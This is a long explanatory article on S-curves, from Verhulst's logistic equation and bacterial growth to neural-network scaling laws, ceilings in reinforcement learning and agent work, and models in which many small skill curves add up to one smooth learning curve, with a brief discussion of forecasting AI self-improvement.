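# S-curves in machine learning, technology and AI self-improvement

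## What an S-curve is and what the nested version claims

An S-curve is the graph of something that grows slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off. Epidemics, bacterial populations and sales of new products often follow roughly this path. The simplest formula for it is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published in 1838 as a model of population. Verhulst had read Thomas Malthus's essay on population, which described unchecked populations as multiplying at a constant rate, and he added a term that slows growth as food and space run short. Biologists rediscovered the formula in the early twentieth century, and forecasters later applied it to technologies including transport, mobile phones and computer chips.

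People on both sides of arguments about AI now use the S-curve. Some expect AI progress to flatten because growth of this kind always does. Others reply that when one approach levelled off, a new one has often taken over, so the field kept advancing. In the nested version, these approaches may themselves be steps in a larger S-curve, which also has a ceiling.

### The logistic curve

Verhulst's equation gives the speed of growth at any moment:

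dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the size of whatever is growing, t is time, and dN/dt is how fast N rises. K is the ceiling that N approaches but does not pass (ecologists call it the carrying capacity). Growth compounds like interest at rate r, but the full rate applies only while N is tiny compared with K. With r = 0.5 a year, N at first doubles about every 1.4 years. The bracket slows growth as N nears K. It is the share of the ceiling that is still free, which the University of Maryland's *Logistic growth* (2007) describes as the percentage of "slots available".

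A larger N speeds up growth because there is more to multiply, but also slows it down because less room remains. Growth is therefore fastest at the midpoint, N = K/2, where N increases by rK/4 per unit of time. This is also the inflection point, where the curve switches from bending upwards to bending downwards.

To get from the speed of growth to the curve itself, collect everything that involves N on one side:

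dN/N + dN/(K − N) = r dt

Integrating both sides gives

ln(N/(K − N)) = r(t − m)

where m is the time at which N reaches half of K. Solving for N then gives the logistic curve:

N(t) = K/(1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

The equation with the logarithm is easier to calculate with. N/(K − N) is the ratio of occupied room to free room, and it grows exponentially throughout, even as N levels off. With a ceiling of 100 and r = 0.5 a year, the ratio is 1/9 at 10% of the ceiling and 9 at 90%, so it has to grow 81-fold, which takes ln(81)/0.5, or about 8.8 years. N reaches the midpoint halfway through that period, when it is growing by 12.5 a year. The climb from 1% to 10% takes 4.8 years, as does the climb from 90% to 99%, because a logistic curve is symmetric about its midpoint.

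The early part of the curve gives very little information about the ceiling. Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and have r = 0.5 a year, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000. After four years they stand at 6.9 and 7.3, a gap that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. After twelve years they stand at 80 and 288. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who had spent 22 years fitting such curves, at least 15,000 of them by his own count, warned in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low. Even when the data cover about half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, he put the error on the ceiling at ±20%, with 95% confidence.

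### Bacteria in a flask

Bacteria are the textbook case because both halves of the equation have an obvious physical meaning. Cells divide, and the flask holds a limited amount of food. Math Insight's *Developing a logistic model to describe bacteria growth* gives measurements of *Vibrio natriegens*, a fast-growing bacterium, taken every 16 minutes for 160 minutes. The table shows some of these measurements, with the percentage growth calculated from the full set.

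| Minutes | Population density | Growth over the next 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.022 | 64% |
| 32 | 0.060 | 68% |
| 64 | 0.169 | 57% |
| 96 | 0.360 | 42% |
| 128 | 0.704 | 17% |
| 144 | 0.827 | 12% |
| 160 | 0.928 | |

For the first hour the population grew by about two thirds in every interval, which is exponential growth. If that had continued, the density at 160 minutes would have been about 3.6, roughly four times the actual figure. In the middle period the percentage growth was already falling, but the number of cells added per interval was still rising, and the largest gain came between minutes 112 and 128. After that, the number added per interval fell too.

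Microbiologists name the phases a little differently. *Interaction analyses based on growth parameters of GWAS*, a paper on two common bacteria, lists a lag phase, when growth rises from zero, an exponential phase, and a stationary phase, when growth falls toward zero. A plain logistic curve has no true lag phase. Its start looks slow only because there are few cells to divide, and percentage growth is highest at that point.

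If the logistic equation holds, a plot of percentage growth against density should be a straight line that falls to zero at the ceiling. The ten points from this flask scatter around such a line, and a least-squares fit puts the ceiling at about 0.98. But the measurements stopped at 0.928, while the population was still growing by about 10% per interval, so even here the ceiling is a short extrapolation from the data.

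Some S-curves are asymmetrical. The Gompertz curve rises fastest at 36.8% of its ceiling (Tjørve and Tjørve, 2017, *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach*), so its slowdown is longer than the logistic curve's. The Richards curve has an extra parameter that moves the steepest point up or down, and it includes the logistic and the Gompertz as special cases.

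S-curves often fit well outside biology too, but the reasons are looser. Modis says that drawing an S-curve requires something that can multiply and a limited niche for it to fill. Jet engines don't reproduce, though one can argue that engineers build each improvement on earlier ones and that physics limits how far a design can go. That argument is an analogy with the flask, and the limit is usually harder to find than the size of a food supply.

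### Neural networks and the axis problem

A neural network is a computer program that uses a large set of adjustable numbers to turn an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Training sets those numbers. The program makes guesses on a large number of examples, called the training data, while a procedure repeatedly measures the error and adjusts each number slightly to reduce it. The total amount of calculation this takes is called compute. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to score and compare finished models. Most benchmarks have a maximum score of 100%, so scores have to level off even if the underlying ability keeps improving.

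In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine clever enough to rewrite itself would produce a cleverer one, and so on, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Small pieces of this loop have existed for years. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord cites 2016 work in which AI found better algorithms for training neural networks.

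Much confusion about S-curves in AI comes from the choice of horizontal axis. A graph may plot a model's performance against training data, compute, research effort on the method, or time, and the same progress can look quite different on each.

Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points every time its training data grows tenfold. Going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 adds 10 points, but the next 9,000 examples add fewer than 3, so the curve flattens when plotted against data. If the developers collect ten times as much data every two years, the score plotted against time rises in a straight line, by 5 points a year. If they run out of data, that line bends, even though the network still learns in the same way. (Real learning curves, which plot error against data, often follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same proportion.) Changing the axis cannot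 remove a ceiling, so if the score cannot exceed 100, collecting data faster only brings it to 100 sooner.

Research effort behaves similarly. If good ideas get harder to find, progress per researcher falls, but progress per year can hold steady while the number of researchers grows. AI systems that do research would add to the effort, so this axis matters a great deal for recursive self-improvement. *the low hanging fruit of ai self improvement*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, draws the process as an S-curve, with the intelligence put into building the next AI on the horizontal axis and the resulting intelligence on the vertical axis. According to a footnote, the S would look less curvy against time, because each new system starts from the level the last one reached and progress does not spend equal time at every level.

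### One curve, a succession, and a nest

An epidemic is an example of a single S-curve. Infections multiply while nearly everyone can still catch the disease, and they tail off when few people still can. Someone who knows how fast the disease spreads and how many people are susceptible can forecast roughly where the curve will end.

In a succession of S-curves, each curve starts from about where the last one levelled off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the airspeed record as an example. Propeller aircraft improved until they neared their limits, then jets took over and improved until the record levelled off at about 3,500 km/h. According to the post, the last technology had reached its limit and nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop a better one. Progress in AI can also stop for lack of money before it reaches a physical limit.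 The curves in a succession usually overlap. Modis calculated that the handover is smoothest when the new process is 3% complete as the old one reaches about 90%. With r = 0.5 a year for both, their midpoints are a little over eleven years apart.

In nested S-curves, the smaller curves are steps of a larger one, which limits how much they can add in total. Modis argued in *Fractal aspects of natural growth* (1994) that one logistic curve can break down into several smaller ones, and he used human growth to date the transitions from babyhood to childhood and from childhood to adolescence. Growth speeds up and then slows in each stage, but adult height caps the total, and the last spurt in adolescence cannot start a new series.

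Both patterns appear in writing about AI. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) models the history of AI as a sum of logistic curves, in which a scientific breakthrough starts new growth each time a generation of methods reaches a bottleneck. The LessWrong post is closer to the nested picture, since it splits one large curve of self-improvement into overlapping smaller ones, each for a kind of work that AI can take over, such as fixing bugs, cleaning data or designing chips. The author writes that the large curve's ceiling could lie beyond the point where the whole planet has become computing hardware, and does not assume that the curve ends soon.

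The claim under test has two parts. The modest part is that each approach levels off. The other part concerns the series of approaches as a whole, which could continue at a steady pace, speed up, or level off itself. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) briefly describes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's version, a "cascade of S-curves" that speeds up because each curve is steeper than the last. Evidence for the modest part does not settle the other, because the series can continue after one approach stalls and can still end after a successful replacement.

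The patterns are also hard to tell apart while progress is still under way. For example, a larger curve with a ceiling of 100 might consist of six steps that add 5, 15, 30, 30, 15 and 5. After the third step, an observer has seen gains of 5, 15 and 30 and could reasonably conclude that progress is accelerating without limit, even though it is already halfway to the ceiling. The observer would see signs of the ceiling only once the later steps shrank, unless they had an independent reason to expect one, such as a law of physics or a known limit on money or fuel.

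The idea of an S-curve can also be stretched to fit almost anything. When Modis suggested to Cesare Marchetti, a veteran of logistic forecasting, that anything that grows will fit a logistic, Marchetti jokingly agreed that "Anything that begins and ends an existence will fit a logistic." If growth passes a predicted ceiling, a defender of S-curves can always say that a new curve has begun, and if growth slows, that the old one has finished. Modis admits that it is not obvious what counts as one growing thing. He thought the Soviet Union a better subject for an S-curve than the United States because it began at a definite moment and stayed closed to the outside world, while the United States kept taking in new people. In AI, whether a new training method starts its own curve or extends the old one is also partly a matter of definition. A forecaster who decides this only after the data arrive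 can fit a curve to any outcome, so the fit is no evidence that the method can predict.

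## How neural networks level off as data and compute grow

The learning curve of a neural network shows how its error on new examples falls as its training data grows. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured such curves for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They split each dataset into subsets, each about twice as large as the last, searched for the best network at each size, and tested all the networks on the same unseen examples. The experiments took roughly 50 years of computing time on graphics processors (GPUs).

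### Three regions of the learning curve

With very little data, a network performs no better than chance. Hestness and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the networks were wrong about 99.9% of the time, the same as random guessing. Below that threshold, adding images made almost no difference.

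With more data than that, the error fell as a power law, and Hestness and colleagues found such a region in all four fields.

Hestness and colleagues expected the curve to flatten again at the irreducible error, which no amount of data removes. Some of this error comes from the task itself. If two diseases look identical on a scan, no program can distinguish them using the scan alone. Mistakes in a test's answer key also add error. If 3% of the answers are wrong, a program that is always right scores only 97%. The researchers had seen this final flattening only in toy problems, so for real applications it was an inference.

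A simple formula covers the power-law region and the approach to the irreducible error:

e(n) = c + a·n^(−b)

Here n is the number of training examples, e(n) is the error, and c is the irreducible error. The constant a sets the height of the curve, and b sets how fast the reducible part of the error shrinks. For small n the formula gives a higher error than random guessing, so it needs a cap at that level.

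Take a task with two equally common classes, where guessing is wrong half the time, and let c = 0.05, a = 3 and b = 0.35. The cap keeps the error rate at 50% up to about 226 examples, so accuracy at 100 examples is 50%. Accuracy then rises to 68% at 1,000 examples, 83% at 10,000, 90% at 100,000 and 93% at a million. On a graph that gives each tenfold increase in data the same width, these points look like an S-curve.

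Above 226 examples, accuracy follows a power law, 0.95 − 3n^(−0.35), rather than a logistic curve. Every tenfold increase in data removes 55% of the remaining gap to 95%, so the gains are largest when the network stops guessing and shrink from then on, whereas a logistic curve would keep accelerating until its midpoint. The lower bend of the S in this example comes entirely from the guessing region, and a real network would probably leave that region more gradually.

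The exponent b varied widely between tasks. The table gives some of the measured values. The last column follows from b, assuming the irreducible error is negligible.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent b | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Wrong first guesses | 0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | Wrong words or word parts | 0.128 | 225 times |
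| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.0936 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.0656 | 39,000 times |

Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would mean that halving the error takes only four times or twice as much data. Language models in particular were improving much more slowly. On linear axes, their error curves would look flat for most of their length, even though the error was still following the power law and was far above its irreducible level.

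Better designs did not make the curves steeper. Hestness and colleagues compared two different kinds of network for predicting words and found almost exactly the same exponent. For predicting characters, a better training procedure lowered the error by about 5% at every data size. They looked for something that would change the exponent and found nothing. A new method could therefore lower error by a fixed proportion without changing how quickly returns to data diminished.

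A network of fixed size can also run out of capacity long before it reaches the irreducible error. In the speech experiments, a network with 1.7 million parameters (adjustable numbers) stopped improving at about 170 hours of recordings. One with 6 million parameters kept improving until about 860 hours, and one with 87 million stayed close to the trend even longer. An engineer with only the smallest network could easily have mistaken its plateau for the limit of speech recognition.

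In machine translation, the errors of single networks with 17 and 48 million parameters fell as training data grew, with power-law exponents of about 0.36 and 0.30, and then flattened. When Hestness and colleagues picked the best network at each data size, they got a longer curve with a shallower exponent of about 0.128, which joins the best results of networks that each level off.

Faults in the training caused some plateaus. The word and character models began to drift above the power law when they trained on 10% and 2% of a billion-word dataset. The researchers took this as a sign that they had chosen poor settings. For large networks, adjusting the number of examples processed at a time and the size of each parameter update usually closed much of the gap.

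### Why accuracy has to flatten

Accuracy on a benchmark cannot exceed 100%, but the odds of a correct answer have no upper limit. Suppose the odds that a model answers a question correctly double every year. If it starts with even odds, its scores in successive years are 50%, 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The yearly gain shrinks from 17 points to 3 even though the odds keep doubling. Mistakes almost halve in each of the last two years, from 111 per 1,000 questions to 59 and then 30.

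Developers usually train language models to reduce a different measure, called loss. For each word the model predicts, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct word. Accuracy depends only on whether the model's top guess was right. If the probability it gives to the correct word rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, accuracy stays at 100%, while the loss falls from 0.105 to 0.010 and then to 0.001.

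Loss can therefore keep falling after accuracy has reached its maximum. Loss also has a floor, because nobody can predict every next word of ordinary text with certainty. That floor depends on the text, so researchers have to estimate it from data, whereas they know the maximum accuracy in advance.

Two measures of accuracy can improve at different rates. Hestness and colleagues scored the same ImageNet networks on whether their first guess was right and on whether the right category was among their top five guesses. Error fell as a power of the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.309 for the first guess and 0.488 for the top five. A benchmark curve therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as on the network's progress.

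### Fitting two curves to the same points

A logistic curve can take the logarithm of the data as its horizontal axis. Researchers often call this a log-sigmoid. For the two-class task it has the form

accuracy = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)/(1 + (n_mid/n)^B)

where A is the ceiling, n_mid is the number of examples at which accuracy has made half of its climb, and B is the steepness. It is Verhulst's curve with ln(n) in place of time, since (n_mid/n)^B equals exp(−B(ln n − ln n_mid)).

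The true ceiling in the earlier task is 95%. Suppose a researcher doesn't know this or the formula that produced the scores, and has only the scores at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. A log-sigmoid can fit all three exactly, but its ceiling is 91.8%. A power law with no irreducible error can fit the last two, missing the score at 1,000 examples by four points, and its ceiling is 100%.

| Training examples | True accuracy | Log-sigmoid | Power law without a floor |
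|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 72.2% |
| 10,000 | 83.1% | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| 100,000 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| 1 million | 92.6% | 91.4% | 93.7% |
| 10 million | 93.9% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| 100 million | 94.5% | 91.8% | 97.7% |

By a million examples, the network has already passed the log-sigmoid's ceiling. Modis warned that fitted ceilings tend to be too low, and this one is too low even though the data are perfectly accurate, purely because the researcher chose the wrong formula. The power law is too optimistic because it leaves out the irreducible error. Its exponent is also too low, at 0.21 instead of 0.35, because the formula can only fit the slowdown by lowering the exponent, when part of the slowdown comes from the irreducible error.

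Measurements of real language models run into the same difficulty. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits loss against training compute. A single power law with a floor gave losses that were too low at small scales and too high at large ones, and its exponent depended on the floor that the researchers assumed. A formula with two power-law terms did better:

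L = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f)

In this formula, a is the floor and C is compute. One of the other two terms fits the steep early fall, and the other fits the slower fall later. Changing the formula lowered the fitted floor from 1.042 to 0.106, so an estimate of how much improvement is left can depend more on the formula than on the measurements. The second term also gives the curve more freedom to bend, so the better fit does not prove that the lower floor is right.

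*The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviewed the research and concluded that no universal model of learning curves exists. Many curves follow a power law or an exponential, but more data sometimes makes performance worse. With some simple classifiers, for example, the error rises to a peak before it falls again. The curves of two methods can also cross, when one does better with little data and the other with a lot.

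They advise trying several formulas, allowing for an error that never reaches zero, and holding out some measurements to test the fit. A formula with several free parameters can overfit the few points on a learning curve, much as a network can overfit its training examples. The best test for a forecaster is to fit the formula to results from smaller training sets and use it to predict results from larger ones.

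### An explicit S-curve in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of output that earned a reward more likely. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned from large amounts of text, especially in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a log-sigmoid to the results:

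R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of correct answers after compute C, on 1,000 mathematics problems that the researchers kept out of training. R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute. In their largest run, B was 1.70, so the factor was about 13.

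The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). The largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of that run, leaving out the unrepresentative first 1,500, and got a ceiling of 64.5%. A fit to the entire run gave 65.5%. The ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points either way in three repeats of a smaller run, so the 1-point difference between the two estimates is within the noise.

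A power law did much worse on the same run. Fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, it gave a ceiling of 100%. Leaving out the data before 5,000 hours lowered that to 74%. The power law gave roughly the right ceiling only when it was fitted to the later part of the run. The power law and the log-sigmoid are almost the same there, because a log-sigmoid far beyond its midpoint approaches its ceiling as a power law.

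The forecast from 50,000 to 100,000 hours began when the curve was already close to its ceiling. The fitted midpoint was 10,909 hours, so the model had made about 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and about 98% by 100,000. Khatri and colleagues also ran a series of 16,000-hour experiments and forecast the second half of each from the first. With the fitted values for their standard recipe, those forecasts started at about 90% of the gain and ended at 97%. The log-sigmoid was clearly better than the power law at predicting a nearby ceiling, but these runs don't show that it could predict one from the lower half of the curve.

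*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fitted the same kind of curve to the cumulative share of problems solved in self-play, in which a system generates its own challenges. It reports a stable ceiling, which fell by only 1.6% when the last 30% of the data was dropped. If the measurements were evenly spaced, though, that 30% covers only about half a doubling of compute, a short stretch on a logarithmic axis.

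In some of the recipes that Khatri and colleagues tested, training became unstable and performance got worse with more compute instead of levelling off smoothly. One common cause was that the model's answers grew so long that the system cut many of them off. The forecasts worked for recipes that stayed stable.

### What moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues could distinguish changes to the training that raised the ceiling from those that only helped the model reach it sooner. The table shows four of their longer runs.

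| Run | Compute at half of the gain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 GPU-hours | 61.0% |
| Longer answers allowed | 11,272 GPU-hours | 64.5% |
| Larger batches | 10,909 GPU-hours | 64.5% |
| Larger model | 4,242 GPU-hours | 71.0% |

Longer answers give the model more room to reason, and larger batches base each update on more attempts. Both raised the performance ceiling but slowed progress so much that they looked worse at first. A developer who compared training recipes only in short runs would have rejected them. A larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

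Some technical details also changed the ceiling. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. A different loss function (the rule that turns rewards into updates) also raised it substantially. Other choices mainly affected speed, such as how the system averaged the results of many attempts and whether the chips generating answers kept working while other chips updated the model.

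However, whether an improvement affected the ceiling or the speed could change. When Khatri and colleagues undid one improvement at a time in their finished recipe, the ceiling stayed within their two-point margin of error, and the differences were mostly in speed. Even the arithmetic fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model at that stage, though it still helped the larger one. The improvements seem to have overlapped, so the rest of the recipe could make up for the loss of any one of them.

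The formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, so a ceiling of 64.5% is a limit for that combination of model, data and recipe. It is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning could achieve with a better starting model. The ceiling also depends on the test. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stagnated early, while scores on held-out problems similar to the training problems were still rising.

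### Rival fits from 2026

Most reinforcement-learning runs stop well before they level off. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) argued that researchers cannot reliably identify a ceiling from such runs. They instead used a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute adds the same number of points. They tested it on small chess models that learned first from records of human games and then from puzzles with a single best move.

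The straight line approximates a short stretch of the log-sigmoid, and it can't continue forever, because a model can't solve more than 100% of the puzzles. Models trained on more human games before reinforcement learning began started at a higher level and gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The slope of the line rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of moves in those games.

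Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two formulas. They trained a language model with 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Over the first 200 training steps, the log-sigmoid and the straight line often looked nearly identical. The researchers then continued to step 350, which almost doubled the compute. The copy that trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The copy that also trained on code levelled off, and the log-sigmoid fitted its results better on several benchmarks and on the average score.

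The quality of the early fit was not enough to choose the right formula. The fitted ceilings were uncertain too. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, fits to the same scores gave the copy trained on mathematics and code a ceiling of 48.5% when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours, and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. The model had reached 36.7% by step 200, almost twelve points below the first ceiling but little more than one below the second. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the two ceilings were 46.6% and 45.8%, and the model had already reached 46.2%, which is above the lower ceiling.

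The ceiling may partly reflect what a model could already do before reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues gave their models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, training on mathematics raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 73.0% to 87.1%, but the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell slightly, from 97.8% to 96.6%. In a sample of 240 questions, the trained model also used fewer distinct methods per question, an average of 2.66, down from 3.24 before training. The model seems to have learned to choose good methods more reliably from the range it already had. If so, that range would limit how much the training could improve it.

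Other tasks don't fit this explanation so well. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the original model rarely solved, the same training raised the share solved at the first attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Shen and colleagues saw both patterns in chess. On easy puzzles, training made the model more likely to choose correct moves it already preferred, and on hard ones it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent. Cheng and colleagues point out that a model may solve a wider range of problems without having learned new methods, since training may only make very rare methods common enough to show up. Either way, where the curve levels off depends partly on the original model's rare successes, which a first-attempt score does not measure.

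### S-curves while an agent works

An AI agent can also improve at a task after training, by trying things and using the feedback. *EdgeBench* (2026), a study by ByteDance's research group Seed, followed five agents on 134 long tasks in areas such as software engineering, scientific research and formal mathematics. Each agent attempted each task three times, with 12 hours per attempt. The horizontal axis here is hours of work on the task, and the vertical axis is the best score so far, averaged over all tasks.

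A log-sigmoid fitted these averages closely. When the researchers fitted the log-sigmoid to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the remaining 5.5 hours to within about one point on a 100-point scale for every agent. They also fitted three other S-shaped formulas. Over the full runs, including some of 28 and 72 hours, the typical error was 0.390 points for the log-sigmoid and between 0.398 and 0.404 for the others. A straight line against the logarithm of time had an error of 0.717, though it had one fewer adjustable parameter. The data show a bend fairly clearly but hardly distinguish one kind of S-curve from another.

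The curves for single tasks looked much less orderly. Some rose steadily, some stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, and others moved irregularly. The smooth S-curve appeared only in the average across tasks, and the log-sigmoid fitted that average better as the researchers included more tasks.

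## How many small S-curves can make one smooth learning curve

In *EdgeBench*, the average improved smoothly even though progress on single tasks was irregular. Similarly, a network in training can learn separate skills abruptly, each at a different time, while its average error falls along a smooth power law. This is probably the best-understood case of S-curves inside a larger curve, because researchers can build a task in which they know every skill and how often it comes up.

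### Counting the skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives a power law from a model in which predicting text takes many skills, such as closing a bracket or adding two numbers. In this model, each prediction needs exactly one of these skills, called quanta, and a network either has a skill or lacks it.

Number the skills from the most common to the rarest. The frequency of words in a text falls roughly as a power of their rank (Zipf's law), and the derivation assumes the same of skills:

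p_k = A·k^(−(1+α))

Here p_k is the share of predictions that need skill k. The positive constant α sets how quickly skills get rarer down the list, and A makes the shares add up to 1.

Assume also that the network learns a skill once its training data contain τ examples of it. Among D training examples, about D·p_k need skill k. The network therefore learns every skill down to number s, where D·p_s = τ. Solving for s gives

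s = (A·D/τ)^(1/(1+α))

The network still fails on predictions that need a skill further down the list. Together, those skills account for a share of about

(A/α)·s^(−α)

Since s grows as D^(1/(1+α)), the remaining error falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). With α = 1, the number of skills grows as the square root of the data and the error shrinks by the same factor, so a hundred times more data cuts the error tenfold. The table shows this for α = 1 and τ = 100.

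| Training examples | Skills learned | Predictions that need an unlearned skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 8.1% |
| 1 million | 77 | 0.78% |
| 100 million | 779 | 0.078% |

Every skill arrives in a single jump, but the jumps soon become too small to see. With α = 1, the second skill removes 39% of the error left at that point, the tenth about 10%, and the thousandth about 0.1%.

The derivation also suggests that a model can keep learning new skills while its learning curve stays almost flat. Hestness and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.0656 for predicting the next word. If that equals α/(1+α), then α is about 0.07, and the number of skills grows almost in proportion to the data. The error barely falls because the new skills are so rarely useful. Halving the error would take about 19,000 times as many skills.

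Network size can also limit the number of skills. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, and its error falls as N^(−α).

Two years earlier, Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had reached the same exponent for data with a program that only memorises. It stores every labelled item it sees and answers correctly if the same item comes up again, so one example is enough. Its expected error after D examples is the chance that the next item is new:

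Σ p_k(1 − p_k)^D

Each term falls exponentially, quickly for common items and slowly for rare ones. If the frequencies follow Zipf's law, the sum falls as a power law with exponent α/(1+α). With a finite list of equally common items, the error falls exponentially. If the frequencies themselves fall exponentially down the list, the error falls roughly as 1/D, much faster than in most real networks. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how frequency varies across the items. Hutter conjectured that explaining the exponents measured in practice, mostly well below 0.5, requires data of unbounded complexity, which in his program means an endless list of items.

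### Five hundred puzzles in one network

To see whether a trained network would behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built a task out of 500 puzzles. The input is a string of zeros and ones. The first 500 digits indicate which puzzle to solve, and the answer depends on three of the next 100 digits. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those three are ones, and 0 otherwise. Each puzzle uses a different set of three, which the network has to discover from examples. This task is called the multitask sparse parity problem (parity means whether a number is odd or even).

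A network that has found only two of the three digits that determine the parity can still only guess, because the third changes the answer half the time. The frequencies of the puzzles followed a power law with α = 0.4.

The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, tracing an upside-down S-curve. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of how frequent the puzzles were, so the average loss fell smoothly. The same happened when the researchers varied the amount of training data from 10,000 to 5 million examples, or the width of the network from 10 to 500 neurons. The results for width were noisier, possibly because a network's random starting values affect which puzzles it learns.

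The experiment showed that the mechanism can work in a trained network, but it could not show that language has the same structure, because the researchers chose the power-law frequencies and puzzles with no reward for partial progress.

### Why each skill follows a logistic curve

The counting argument treats each skill as a sudden switch. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived the shape of the transition from the way training adjusts a network's numbers. In their simplified model, the strength R of a skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, u and v, which stand for two layers of a network. Training changes u in proportion to v and to the remaining gap between R and its target S. It changes v in the same way, in proportion to u. If u and v start out equal, the strength grows as

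dR/dt = 2ηp_k·R(S − R)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. This is Verhulst's logistic equation with a ceiling of S and a growth rate of 2ηp_kS. While both numbers are close to zero, neither can change much. As they grow, each speeds up the other, until the gap to the target closes. The two layers do for a skill what cell division does for bacteria in a flask, so here the logistic curve is more than an analogy.

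A skill's growth rate is proportional to how often it comes up, so the time the kth skill takes to reach its midpoint is proportional to k^(1+α). With α = 0.6, the second skill takes 3 times as long as the first, the third about 6 times and the fifth about 13 times. The climb also takes longer by the same factor. On a logarithmic time axis, all the skills follow the same S-curve, with rarer skills further to the right.

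Nam and colleagues credit Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli with a similar 2014 model of deep linear networks, which have several layers but can only compute weighted sums of their inputs. Even these networks learn through plateaus and rapid transitions, because training multiplies the layers together.

The simplified model already contains the parity functions, whereas a real network has to learn them. To correct for this, Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a single puzzle and found that it learned about 22 times more slowly than the uncorrected model. With that correction, the model predicted roughly when each skill would appear in a network learning five puzzles. They also estimated from one puzzle that a skill needs about 800 examples and four neurons, and used those estimates to predict how all five skills would depend on the amount of data and the width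 of the network.

The model was better at predicting when a skill would start to appear than when the network would finish learning it. The real network took longer to reach full strength because it used several neurons for each skill, and some of them learned slowly. Each neuron followed its own S-curve, so even the curve for a single skill was a sum of smaller S-curves. With little data, the real network's transitions were more abrupt than the model's. With few neurons, results varied a lot between runs, and some networks learned a rare puzzle instead of a more common one.

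A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, also followed the predicted timing. With α = 0.9, the time each of the five skills took to reach 5% of its full strength grew roughly as k^1.9.

Nam and colleagues also calculated what happens when the simplified model's size and training time both vary. A model with room for N skills learns the N most common ones and then levels off, while a larger one keeps improving. The lowest loss for each amount of compute C falls as C^(−α/(2+α)). Hestness and colleagues found a similar pattern in translation networks.

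### Evidence from language models

Language models have no official list of skills, so the evidence for them is less direct. Michaud and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). The average loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model was off this trend, and they left it out of the fit. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes.

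They explained the gradual cases by supposing that these tokens need several skills, which models acquire at different sizes. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute with curves for single tokens, because a sharp drop would be attributed to one skill and a gradual decline to several. The researchers said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they acknowledged that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

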